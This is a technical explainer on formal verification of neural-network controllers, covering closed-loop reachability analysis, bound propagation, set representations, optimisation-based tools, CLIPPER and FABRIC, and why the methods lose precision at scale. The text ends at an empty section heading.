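# Formal Verification of Neural-Network Controllers: Where Proofs Stop Scaling and What Bug-Finding Tools Still Deliver

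## What does it mean to prove a neural-network controller safe?

A neural-network controller is a neural network that steers a machine by turning measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, into a command, such as an acceleration. Researchers have trained such networks for cars, quadrotors, spacecraft docking and aircraft collision avoidance. Many learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, and others learned to imitate an existing controller. Neither method guarantees how the network will behave in a particular situation. According to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty is that the consequences of an action may appear only several steps later, even though the requirement is often easy to state (a vehicle must not hit another).

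Formal verification means trying to settle such questions by proof. An engineer writes down the machine's equations of motion, the network's weights and a precise statement of what must or must not happen, and a program tries to prove that the statement holds in every case it covers. Control engineers call the machine the plant. The plant and the controller network, acting on each other over time, form the closed loop.

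Teams that build such programs compare them every year in a friendly competition at ARCH, a workshop on applied verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems. One problem, adaptive cruise control, is small enough to write out in full.

### The loop

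Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and keeps it at a safe distance from the car in front. The benchmark has two cars, the "ego" car, which the network controls, and the "lead" car. Position $x$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$ describe each of them, so the plant has six state variables. Both cars obey the same equations, in which a dot marks a rate of change and $c$ is the commanded acceleration:

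$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

The third equation is the only substantive one. It makes the actual acceleration follow the commanded acceleration with a lag of about half a second. Its last term is air drag, which reduces the acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s² at 30 m/s.

The controller network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap to the lead car (1.4 s), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Its single output is $c$ for the ego car.

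At time zero the network reads its inputs and computes a command. The ego car holds that command for 0.1 seconds, the control period, and covers about three metres while both cars move according to the equations. The network then reads the new values and the cycle repeats. In five seconds the network runs 50 times, and each output helps to determine the next input. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) treats this feedback as the fundamental challenge of the closed loop.

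Holding the command constant between readings (sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold) can change whether a safety property is met. Another of the 12 benchmarks is a pendulum that must swing into a permitted range of angles within half a second and stay there for the next half second. Three tools proved this for a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only networks that act continuously, and in that version a run from one corner of the starting range reaches the permitted angles too late. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) notes that most analysis methods assume a fixed control period. A result from one of these methods therefore applies only to that period.

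### The claim and its negation

A closed loop can be called safe or unsafe only after someone fixes the allowed starting states (the initial set), the length of time (the horizon) and what the system must avoid. The formal statement to be checked is the specification. Sasaki and colleagues fix all three conditions for cruise control as follows.

| Part of the claim | Value in the cruise-control benchmark |
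|---|---|
| Initial set, lead car | position 90 to 110 m, speed 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Initial set, ego car | position 10 to 11 m, speed 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Accelerations at the start | zero for both cars |
| Event | the lead car brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s² |
| Horizon | 5 s, or 50 control periods |
| Condition | distance ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × ego speed |

At 30 m/s the safe distance comes to 52 metres, and at the start the cars are between 79 and 100 metres apart. The condition is much stricter than the absence of a crash, since a violation can occur with half a football pitch between the bumpers. Written out with $X_0$ for the initial set, $D(t)$ for the distance and $v_{ego}(t)$ for the ego car's speed, the claim is:

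$$\text{for every } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and every } t \in [0,5]: \quad D(t) \ge 10 + 1.4\,v_{ego}(t)$$

Its negation is:

$$\text{there is an } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and a } t \in [0,5] \text{ such that} \quad D(t) < 10 + 1.4\,v_{ego}(t)$$

A safety proof must cover every state in the initial set, which contains infinitely many. Simulating 100 values for each of the four quantities that vary would take 100 million runs and would still prove nothing about the states in between. A proof therefore has to treat all the states together, usually by computing a set that encloses every state the loop can reach. Refuting the safety claim takes only one starting state that leads to a violation, called a counterexample. For example, one of the competition's double-pendulum controllers fails its specification when both angles and both angular velocities start at 1.3, and anyone with the model can quickly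 rerun that case.

"Every" also covers anything else that can vary. VerticalCAS, a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, has nine networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, and after most advisories the pilot may choose among several accelerations. In one case, an aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below it. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved the system safe assuming the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. With the same networks and starting states, both found a violation when the pilot picks the worst one. The full safety claim covers every choice by the pilot, so it is false for these starting states.

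"At every time" needs the same care, because a proof may check only separate moments. *OVERT* (2021), a verification algorithm for nonlinear plants, uses the same cruise-control condition with the same constants, but requires it only at steps 1 to 55. The distance between two cars hardly changes between steps, so little is lost. The gap matters more for aircraft. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) check for collisions once a second, a simplification they acknowledge, in a model where each aircraft can fly at up to 1,200 feet per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed close 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide near mid-air collision zone undetected. The definition of certified safety in Kresse and colleagues rules out this gap by requiring that all states visited between two controller updates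 avoid the unsafe set.

The time horizon of a safety proof usually gets too little scrutiny. Under the benchmark's equations, an ego car that ignored the lead car and held its speed would still satisfy the five-second claim, because even from the least favourable starting state the distance would shrink only from 79 to about 67 metres, well above the required 52. The same car would break the condition less than two seconds after the horizon ends, because the lead car is by then down to about 23 m/s and still braking. The proof excludes a network that behaves badly early on, such as by speeding up hard. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object to time-bounded guarantees on these grounds, noting that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. A bounded computation can sometimes prove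 safety for all time. If the set of states reachable after one more step lies inside the set from the step before, and no unsafe state has been reached so far, then no new states can be reached later, and Kresse and colleagues count such a controller as certified for an infinite horizon.

An earlier and harder version of the benchmark shows how much the verdict depends on the remaining choices. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, analysed a cruise-control network of the same size, with the lead car braking at −5 m/s² from a starting distance of roughly 60 metres. With a linear plant model, their tool proved safety when the lead car started at 27 m/s or faster and found violations when it started slower. With the small drag term added and time treated as continuous, they were surprised to find that every starting range they tried was unsafe. A proof that "the controller is safe" therefore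 covers one network, one set of equations, one initial set and one horizon.

Some specifications require the plant to reach a goal, instead of or as well as avoiding unsafe states. The competition's unicycle, a simple model of a car, must arrive in a small target region within ten seconds. The competition's navigation robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the end. As with avoidance, the proof must show that the plant succeeds from every starting state, and one run that misses the goal shows that the specification does not hold.

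### Three verdicts

A verification tool returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that it has proved the claim, "falsified" means that it has found a counterexample, and "unknown" means that it has done neither. A claim is in principle either true or false, but some verdicts are "unknown" because tools rarely compute the exact reachable set, which is the set of all states that the loop can actually be in. They usually compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the reachable set.

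If the larger set does not touch the unsafe states, neither does anything inside it, which completes the proof. A tool is sound if it never calls an unsafe modelled system safe, and tools usually achieve this by over-approximation. If the larger set does touch the unsafe states, the overlap may contain real behaviour or only the surplus added by the approximation, and the computed set alone is not enough to tell which. In this case, Tran and colleagues simulate 1,000 runs from random starting states and return "unsafe" if any run violates the specification and "unknown" otherwise. CORA instead simulates first. When a run appears to violate the specification, it encloses that run in a rigorously computed set, because ordinary simulations have rounding errors.

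In the 2026 results, some tools returned "unknown" for systems that other tools proved safe. CORA returned "unknown" for the second double-pendulum controller after about six seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the same claim in 67 seconds by splitting the initial set into 225 pieces and treating each separately, and JuliaReach proved it in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. On the quadrotor, CORA and CROWN-Reach reached a proof, while JuliaReach returned "unknown". Both systems met their specifications, so each "unknown" reflected one tool's precision at one group of settings.

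It would be equally wrong to read "unknown" as "probably safe". For the spacecraft-docking benchmark, neither CORA nor JuliaReach could prove or disprove the safety claim, although every simulation looked fine. JuliaReach did find a proof after halving the range of starting velocities. For the full range, Sasaki and colleagues count the problem as unsolved, and a counterexample may or may not exist.

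Better engineering can reduce the number of undecided cases but cannot eliminate them in general. Some simple loops can be analyzed exactly. If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLU neurons, which output either zero or their input, the tool of Tran and colleagues can compute the exact reachable set over a bounded number of steps. It then needs only two verdicts, safe and unsafe, but takes much longer. For sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, Kresse and colleagues cite work from the 1990s showing that exact reachability is undecidable, so no sound program can decide every case.

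### Rules for the network alone

Much of the research on neural-network verification leaves out the plant. It proves open-loop properties, which concern a single execution of the network: for every input in a given set, the output avoids a given set of bad outputs. VNN-COMP is a separate annual competition for such problems. These proofs are easier to get, but proving a list of sensible input-output rules does not replace a safety proof.

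ACAS Xu, the best-studied case, shows why that fails. It is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its designers started from a very large lookup table, and researchers compressed an early version of it into 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The system switches between the networks according to its previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated. One rule engineers wrote for these networks is that the system must command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Tran and colleagues proved that 42 of the 45 networks obey it.

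When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, only five of the 45 networks run, and all five are among the 42. Bak and Tran nevertheless found near mid-air collisions at equal altitude, in a model with perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight ahead. In one counterexample, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is slow and the turn does not prevent the near collision. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when an advisory turns it back in. A rule about single advisories does not exclude either case, because each results from a sequence of advisories and the speeds of the two aircraft.

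An input-output rule for cruise control has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer proves that the network commands full braking whenever the distance comes within five metres of the safe minimum. A car closing in at 20 m/s covers those five metres in about a quarter of a second, before the half-second lag lets the brakes take hold, so the loop violates the specification even though the network satisfies the rule. In some states that are not yet unsafe, no available command can prevent a later violation, and an input-output rule written without the equations of motion cannot identify those states.

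A rule derived from the equations of motion can be enough to prove a controller safe. Teuber and colleagues begin with a control envelope, which describes the commands permissible in each state, and use a logic for hybrid systems to prove that any controller inside the envelope keeps the plant safe for unlimited time. In their cruise-control example, full braking is always permissible, and other accelerations are permissible only under conditions on the distance and the relative speed. They then derive an open-loop property from the envelope, that the network chooses a permissible command in every state the safety proof covers. If an open-loop tool verifies this property, the safety proof transfers to the network with no time limit. The hard part is then finding the envelope and proving it safe, and the result depends on the envelope's assumptions. The example assumes that the car in front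 drives at a constant speed, so the guarantee does not cover the competition benchmark, in which the lead car brakes.

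## How do verification tools compute what the controlled system can do?

Unless someone has worked out a control envelope, a tool has to follow the closed loop through time, moving the whole initial set forward at once. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define the computation by a recursion:

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = f(R_t)$$

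Here $X_0$ is the initial set, and $f$ advances the closed loop, including the network, by one control period. Applied to a set, $f$ gives every state reachable from that set in one period. Tools usually compute an over-approximation $\hat R_t$ at each step instead of the exact set. Soundness carries over from one step to the next because, if $\hat R_t$ contains every state the loop can be in now and the tool encloses every successor of $\hat R_t$, the result contains every state the loop can be in one period later. Over-approximation loses precision, and the tools differ mainly in where they lose it.

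### One control period

In the cruise-control benchmark, the tool starts from the initial set, a box with one range for each of the six state variables. From those ranges it computes the inputs the network can receive, such as a relative speed between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s, and then bounds the commands the network can give for those inputs. It applies the equations of motion to the box for 0.1 seconds, allowing every command within those bounds, and checks the specification on the resulting set. The smallest distance in the set must exceed the safe distance at the largest ego speed. At the start, the margin is almost 27 metres. The set at the end of each 0.1-second period becomes the starting set for the next, and 50 rounds cover the horizon.

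For a goal specification, the whole reachable set must lie inside the goal region, because if the set only overlaps the region, some runs may miss it.

The cars also move between the 0.1-second marks. A tool for continuous time therefore encloses all the states in between as well, and the result is a tube around every possible run, which specialists call a flowpipe. Other tools first replace the differential equation $\dot x = g(x)$ with a stepwise rule, usually the forward Euler method:

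$$x_{k+1} = x_k + g(x_k)\,\Delta t$$

A proof for the stepwise system does not automatically cover the original one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) also warn in *Closing the Loop* that a tool's performance on one version may not carry over to the other, because the two loops behave differently. A tool can extend a proof to the original system by adding a certified bound on the discretisation error at every step and an enclosure of the system's states between steps. Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe this extension in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, but their own certificates cover only the stepwise system.

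### Bounding the network

Two of the four tools in the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach and immrax, bound the commands by linear bound propagation, which carries straight-line bounds through the network. Take one ReLU neuron whose input $x$ lies somewhere between −1 and 2. Its output is $\max(0,x)$, a graph with a kink at zero. The tightest straight line above this graph joins its endpoints, $(-1, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$:

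$$\max(0,x) \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for the graph. A common rule is to choose the one that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower bounds. Here that is the diagonal, $\alpha = 1$, which leaves an area of 1.5, compared with 3 for the flat line, $\alpha = 0$.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $x = 0$, where the neuron outputs 0 and the line gives 2/3. If the neuron's input range lay entirely on one side of zero, there would be no error, because the ReLU is already a straight line there. Only neurons whose input can take either sign, which verification researchers call unstable, introduce error.

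Weighted sums of straight lines are straight lines, so the steps between neurons add no error, and the tool composes layers by substitution. Consider a small network that limits its input to the range from 0 to 1:

$$y = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$$

Let $x$ again lie between −1 and 2. The second neuron's input then lies between −2 and 1, its upper line is $\tfrac13 x + \tfrac13$, and its lower line is $\alpha(x-1)$. An upper bound on $y$ uses the upper line of the neuron with the plus sign and the lower line of the neuron with the minus sign:

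$$y \;\le\; \tfrac23 x + \tfrac23 - \alpha(x-1)$$

With $\alpha = 2/3$ the terms in $x$ cancel, leaving $y \le 4/3$. The best lower bound, found the same way, is −1/3. The true range is 0 to 1. The cruder method of subtracting the second neuron's range (0 to 1) from the first's (0 to 2) gives −1 to 2. The lines can give tighter bounds because both neurons depend on the same $x$, so part of their error cancels, but only if the slopes are well chosen. The slopes chosen by the smallest-area rule give −1 to 2 again. For this reason α-CROWN, a widely used version of the method, tunes the slopes by gradient steps. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is sound, so the tuning cannot invalidate the bound.

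In a deeper network the tool starts at the output and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain. It needs an input range for every neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines, and it usually gets these ranges from a quick forward pass with plain intervals. The result is a pair of linear functions that enclose the network $\pi$ over the whole input set:

$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b}$$

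A linear function on a box reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, so the tool can compute numerical limits directly. Graphics processors can run the calculation for many input sets in parallel. The method also works for smooth neurons, such as sigmoid and tanh, with different bounding lines.

A closed-loop tool gains more from linear bounds on the network's output than from numerical limits. Suppose the plant has one state $x$ between −1 and 2, the network commands $u = -\max(0,x)$, and the next state is $x + u/2$. The command lies between −2 and 0. If the tool assumes that any command in this range can occur at any state, it computes a next state between −2 and 2. The lower limit comes from pairing the state −1 with the command −2, which the network gives only at the state 2. The linear bounds from the single neuron, with $\alpha = 1$, place the next state between $\tfrac23 x - \tfrac13$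 and $\tfrac12 x$, and therefore between −1 and 1, which is the true range.

Everett and colleagues built their method on this observation, whereas some earlier tools had allowed both extreme commands at every state. For a linear plant, substituting the network's linear bounds gives bounds on the next state that are linear in the current state. Their extremes over the current set can then be found with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that is fast to solve. The method represents sensor noise and disturbances as ranges, so users don't need to know their probabilities. Everett and colleagues also divided the initial set into cells and analysed each one separately, which tightened the result further because fewer neurons are unstable over a small cell.

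### The shape of the set

Between periods the tool has to store the set, and the shape it uses determines which relations between the state variables survive.

A box stores only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Suppose a plant rotates the square with corners at $(\pm1, \pm1)$ by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice its area, so half of the box consists of states that no run can be in after the rotation.

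A zonotope stores a centre $c$ and a list of direction vectors $g_1, \dots, g_q$, called generators:

$$\{\, c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_q g_q \;:\; \text{each } \beta_j \in [-1,1] \,\}$$

The turned square is a zonotope with two slanted generators, so the turn adds no error. The same holds for every linear map, because the tool only multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix. A factor $\beta_j$ can appear in several coordinates, which records that those coordinates vary together. However, zonotopes are convex and symmetric about their centre, so they cannot exactly represent the curved sets that nonlinear equations of motion produce.

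Polynomial zonotopes remove that limit by allowing powers and products of the factors. With one factor $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ form a piece of a parabola, while any ordinary zonotope containing that curve must also contain points off it. In the definition that Xie and Alanwar use, the set has a dependent part, whose shared factors keep the relations between coordinates, and an independent part, an ordinary zonotope that can hold accumulated error. Polynomial equations map a polynomial zonotope exactly to another one. Each operation adds terms, though, so the tool regularly trims the description, and the relations it drops become error. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so a tool has to approximate a sigmoid neuron with a polynomial and add a bound on the error.

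A Taylor model also combines a polynomial and an error term. The polynomial expresses the current state as a function of the starting state and time, and an interval bounds everything the polynomial misses. As long as the interval stays small, the tool can still match starting states to the current states they lead to, but it can't recover this link for error that has gone into the interval.

Either way, the tool needs a polynomial that is accurate over the whole set, and the usual choice is a truncated Taylor series around the set's centre. This works badly for some functions. Xie and Alanwar approximate $1/(1+25x^2)$ on the range −1 to 1 with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and a higher degree makes it worse, because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers $\pm 0.2i$ and the series therefore converges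 only within 0.2 of the centre. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Sigmoid switches in a controller cause the same problem, and a sharper switch narrows the range a Taylor series can cover. For polynomial equations of motion, the two methods gave identical sets in all 280 paired runs.

The tools in the annual competition and their main relatives combine these ingredients differently:

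| Tool | Sets for the plant's states | Treatment of the network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| POLAR | Taylor models | polynomial arithmetic |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | linear bounds |
| immrax | boxes or polytopes | linear bounds |

immrax computes a set with a single simulation. It enlarges the system so that its variables describe the limits of a set instead of one state, and one run of the enlarged system traces an enclosure of all runs of the original. NNV, the tool of Tran and colleagues, uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes except that linear inequalities restrict the factors. A star can therefore be any bounded convex shape with flat faces, and NNV can cut it exactly where a ReLU neuron switches. The pieces multiply quickly. In the comparison by *OVERT*, which used a version of NNV from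 around 2020, the tool was tracking nearly two million of them by the eighth step of one benchmark with a cart on a spring.

CORA and POLAR propagate one kind of object through both the network and the plant. This preserves the relation between state and command, but it restricts the analysis of the network to methods that control engineers developed for plants. CROWN-Reach and immrax treat the network and the plant separately, so they can use the fast linear bounds on large networks. According to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, the drawback is that these tools have to work across two different abstractions. CROWN-Reach recovers part of the relation between state and command by inserting the network's linear bounds into the Taylor models symbolically, and regains more precision by splitting the initial set.

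### One optimisation problem for network and plant

A second family of tools does not push a set through the loop. It writes the network and the plant as constraints in one optimisation problem and lets a general-purpose solver find the extremes. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program. All its constraints are linear, but some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. A single 0–1 variable $b$ describes the neuron with input between −1 and 2 exactly:

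$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le 2b, \qquad y \le x + 1 - b$$

With $b=1$ the constraints force $y = x$, and with $b=0$ they force $y = 0$. If the solver lets $b$ take fractional values, the tightest upper limit on $y$ is $\tfrac23 x + \tfrac23$, the same line as before. Linear bound propagation and integer programming thus start from the same relaxation. The integer solver then determines each neuron's state. This gives the exact answer, but in the worst case each unstable neuron doubles the work.

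The plant's equations are nonlinear, so a linear program cannot represent them exactly. *OVERT* first breaks each equation into elementary operations by introducing extra variables, so that $\sin(x^2 + y - \log z)$ becomes a square, a logarithm, a sine and some additions. It rewrites a product as the exponential of a sum of logarithms, after a shift that keeps the logarithms' arguments positive. It then encloses each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear bounds. Where the function is convex, the upper bound consists of chords and the lower bound of tangents, and where it is concave, the reverse holds. The algorithm places the breakpoints to minimise the area between each bound and the function, and it moves both bounds slightly outwards to absorb rounding errors.

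The tool can then link several control periods by using the end state of one as the start state of the next. To find the reachable set after ten steps, it uses the solver to compute the minimum and maximum of each state variable, which takes 12 optimisations for the cruise-control plant. To check a claim directly, it adds the claim's negation as a constraint and checks whether any solution exists. If none does, the claim holds at that step. A solution may be a real violation, or it may exist only because of the slack between the chains. Solvers stop with a small gap between the best solution found and the proved limit, and OVERT builds its sets from the proved limit to stay sound.

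OVERT calls a set concrete when the solver has reduced it to numerical ranges, and calls a computation symbolic when several steps stay linked as constraints. Linking more steps gives tighter sets but a larger program, so the tool mixes the two. For one pendulum controller with a 25-step horizon, computing boxes one step at a time took under four minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove the claim. The proof needed linked runs ending at steps 10, 20 and 25, which brought the total time to just under 12 minutes.

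OvertPoly, the tool of *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), keeps the integer program but encloses each of the plant's equations as a whole instead of taking it apart. It stores a lower and an upper value at every point of a grid over the state space, divides the space between the points into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and joins the stored values by flat faces. The true function lies between the two resulting surfaces. With both tools, large networks produce too many 0–1 variables. Both also require piecewise-linear activation functions, which excludes sigmoid and tanh controllers.

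### CLIPPER: splitting the unrolled loop

For networks without a plant, the leading verifiers combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound, which tightens bounds that are too loose to settle a claim. The verifier first bounds the quantity in question and stops if the bounds settle the claim or it finds a real counterexample. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and bounds each part again. For the limiter network, linear bounds put the output between −1/3 and 4/3. Splitting the input range at zero tightens them. To the left of zero, both neurons output zero, so $y = 0$. To the right, the first neuron passes $x$ through unchanged, only the second is unstable, and the bounds are exactly 0 and 1.

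In that example the split cuts the input range and also fixes the state of a neuron, because the first neuron takes $x$ directly as input. Deeper in a network, a tool must choose between the two. An input split halves the range of an input variable. A neuron split assumes a neuron is on in one branch and off in the other. Plain bound propagation treats each neuron separately and cannot use such an assumption elsewhere, so a variant called β-CROWN includes it as a penalty term with an adjustable weight.

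CLIPPER, the September 2026 algorithm of Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, applies this machinery to the closed loop. The plant was the obstacle, because bound propagation has ready-made lines for a fixed list of operations but not for a whole function of several variables, such as a car's speed times the cosine of its heading. CLIPPER starts from OvertPoly's grid enclosure and replaces the two faceted surfaces with two flat ones. For example, suppose the function is $x^2$ between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, upper values of 0, 1 and 4, and lower values 0.25 below those. With a slope of 2, the lowest line on or above all the upper values is $2x$, and the highest line on or below all the lower values is $2x - 1.25$. The curve lies between these lines. The construction is sound for any slope, so CLIPPER can search for good slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for neurons.

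With the plant in this form, CLIPPER makes one copy of the control period for each period in the horizon and feeds the state each copy produces into the next. Each copy contains the controller network, one node for each nonlinear function of the plant, and a weighted sum that produces the next state. CLIPPER can then propagate linear bounds through the whole chain as if it were one deep network.

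When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER chooses between two kinds of split. A neuron split fixes one neuron of one copy of the controller. An enclosure refinement cuts the range of one state variable at one time step, which gives every plant function that uses this variable tighter planes on each side of the cut. In the $x^2$ example, a cut at 1 allows slopes of 1 and 3 on the two halves, and the gap between the lines shrinks from 1.25 to 0.25. An enclosure refinement can cut at any time step, while ordinary input splitting can cut only the initial set. To decide where to split, CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate would improve the bound.

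Each design choice trades tighter sets against longer running time. On a simple car model, breaking the plant's functions into elementary pieces gave sets about 3.3 times smaller than the single planes did, but took seven times as long. In a comparison on only two benchmarks, enclosure refinement gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial set alone with the same number of splits, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

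CLIPPER uses concrete reachability by default. This method computes a box for each step and starts the next step from that box, which loses every relation between variables and between steps. For example, if the square from before is turned by 45 degrees, its box reaches from −1.41 to 1.41 in each direction, and turning that whole box by another 45 degrees gives a box from −2 to 2. The true set is the original square, from −1 to 1, because the two turns add up to 90 degrees. Symbolic reachability avoids this loss by writing the state at every step as linear bounds in the starting state and the disturbances. In this example, it gives the coordinates after the second turn as $-y_0$ and $x_0$, so the bounds are exact.

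With a nonlinear plant, some error remains because CLIPPER can draw its planes only over a known range of states, which it takes from the concrete boxes. So when it splits a state in mid-horizon, it recomputes the later boxes for each part. It runs the symbolic calculation only at steps where the concrete boxes fail the check. It reports boxes in either case, which is probably why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, does better on benchmarks where a vehicle turns.

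### Backward reachability and FABRIC

A tool can also work backward from the unsafe states, computing which states could lead into them. If none of those states lies in the initial set, the controlled system is safe. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish predecessors that may reach a target, because at least one disturbance takes them there, from those that must reach it, because every disturbance does.

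To prove that the loop avoids unsafe states, a tool computes a set containing every state that may reach them, and this set can safely include extra states. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the tool computes a set of states that are all guaranteed to reach it. This set can omit some states that reach the goal, but it can't include any that might not, because a run from a wrongly included state could miss the goal.

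Computing either set is hard because neural networks are hard to run in reverse. A tool can use an integer program to find the smallest and largest values of each state variable for which the next state lies in the target. The solver needs a starting range for the unknown earlier states, and without further knowledge that range is the plant's whole operating domain. The enclosures of the plant are very loose over such a wide range. FABRIC therefore solves the program, uses the resulting box as the new range, and repeats until the box stops shrinking. On a benchmark for controlling an aircraft's orientation, this repetition cut the volume of the five-step backward set by a factor of about 200.

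For the goal, FABRIC looks for a box inside the set of possible predecessors and then checks it by forward analysis. Its most successful version samples points, keeps those whose successors all land in the goal, and fits the largest box inside the region that the kept points span. If the forward sets from this box stay within the goal, FABRIC certifies the box, and otherwise it tries a smaller one.

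FABRIC then divides a horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the initial set and $B$ backward steps from the target. The goal claim holds if the forward set at step $F$ lies inside the certified box of states that must reach the goal $B$ steps later. The avoidance claim requires every forward set up to step $F$ to miss the unsafe states, and the forward set at step $F$ to also miss every state that may reach them within the remaining $B$ steps. At least three quarters of the steps run forward, because each backward step contains a forward problem and takes more computation.

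How much time this saves depends on the benchmark. For the car model with 50 steps, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues ran 47 steps forward and three backward. Proving both the goal and the avoidance claim took a half to a quarter of the time that forward analysis alone needed. Replacing three steps saved that much, which suggests that the last forward steps take by far the longest. On the cart with a spring, where forward analysis takes two or three seconds, the backward part only added time. On the aircraft benchmark, proving the avoidance claim took about 40 per cent less time than the forward run, but proving the goal claim took longer, and proving both took up to twice as long as the forward run.

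## Why does the computation break down as systems grow?

Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle to verifying nonlinear loops. Tools that propagate sets through the loop lose too much precision, so they often finish quickly but return "unknown". Tools that solve one large optimisation problem cannot handle large networks and may not finish.

### Lost dependencies

Suppose a plant has a single state $x$, the network commands $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$, so the state halves at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only these two ranges has to allow the state 1 together with the command 0.5, even though the network would command −0.5 there, so it computes a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. After ten steps it is 58 times as wide as the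 initial range, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its initial width.

The computation breaks down because interval arithmetic treats every quantity as unrelated to every other. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a short example. For $x$ between 0 and 1, interval subtraction puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although it is always zero.

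According to *ReachNN* (2019), early closed-loop methods lost the dependencies between the plant's state and the controller's command because they passed the command to the plant analysis as plain intervals. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) warned that simply joining a differential equation solver to a network verifier "suffers from severe overestimation errors". *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) still listed preserving these dependencies among the key challenges.

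Linear bounds or polynomials in the state keep most of the link between state and command. Suppose a tool knows that the command lies within $e$ of $-0.5x$. The half-width $r$ of the computed range then follows the first rule below. If the tool loses the link, it follows the second:

$$r_{t+1} = 0.5\,r_t + e \qquad\qquad r_{t+1} = 1.5\,r_t + e$$

The half-width settles at $2e$ under the first rule, however long the horizon, but grows without limit under the second, even if $e$ is tiny. The factor multiplying $r_t$ therefore matters more over a long horizon than the error of any single step.

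In a real system $e$ is not constant, because a wider set is harder to approximate. The thinnest straight strip around the curve $x^2$ between $-r$ and $r$ has thickness $r^2$, so doubling the width of the set quadruples the error. A simple model of a stable loop with an error of this kind is

$$r_{t+1} = 0.8\,r_t + 0.2\,r_t^2$$

A set that starts with half-width 0.9 shrinks to 0.24 in 17 steps, while one that starts at 1.1 grows to 2 in ten steps and to about 1,480 in the next seven. The loop's stability shrinks the set faster than approximation error enlarges it only when the half-width is below 1. A computed set can therefore stay small for most of the horizon and then blow up within a few steps, and a modest reduction of the initial set can turn an "unknown" into a proof.

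Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, measured the growth on a small example with two state variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - x_1^3, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = u$$

In an example from Tian and colleagues, both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9. The tool POLAR approximates the network's command, and then the motion of the plant, with a polynomial plus an error interval. From the third step to the fourth, the interval for the command grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, and the interval for the motion grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. A command interval that wide gives almost no information about what the controller will do. A thousand simulated runs stayed in a much smaller region, and Tian and colleagues conclude that approximating the network causes most of the excess. They chose the example to motivate a method that avoids this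 approximation, so it is weak evidence about other systems, but it illustrates well how each error increases the other.

### Wrapping

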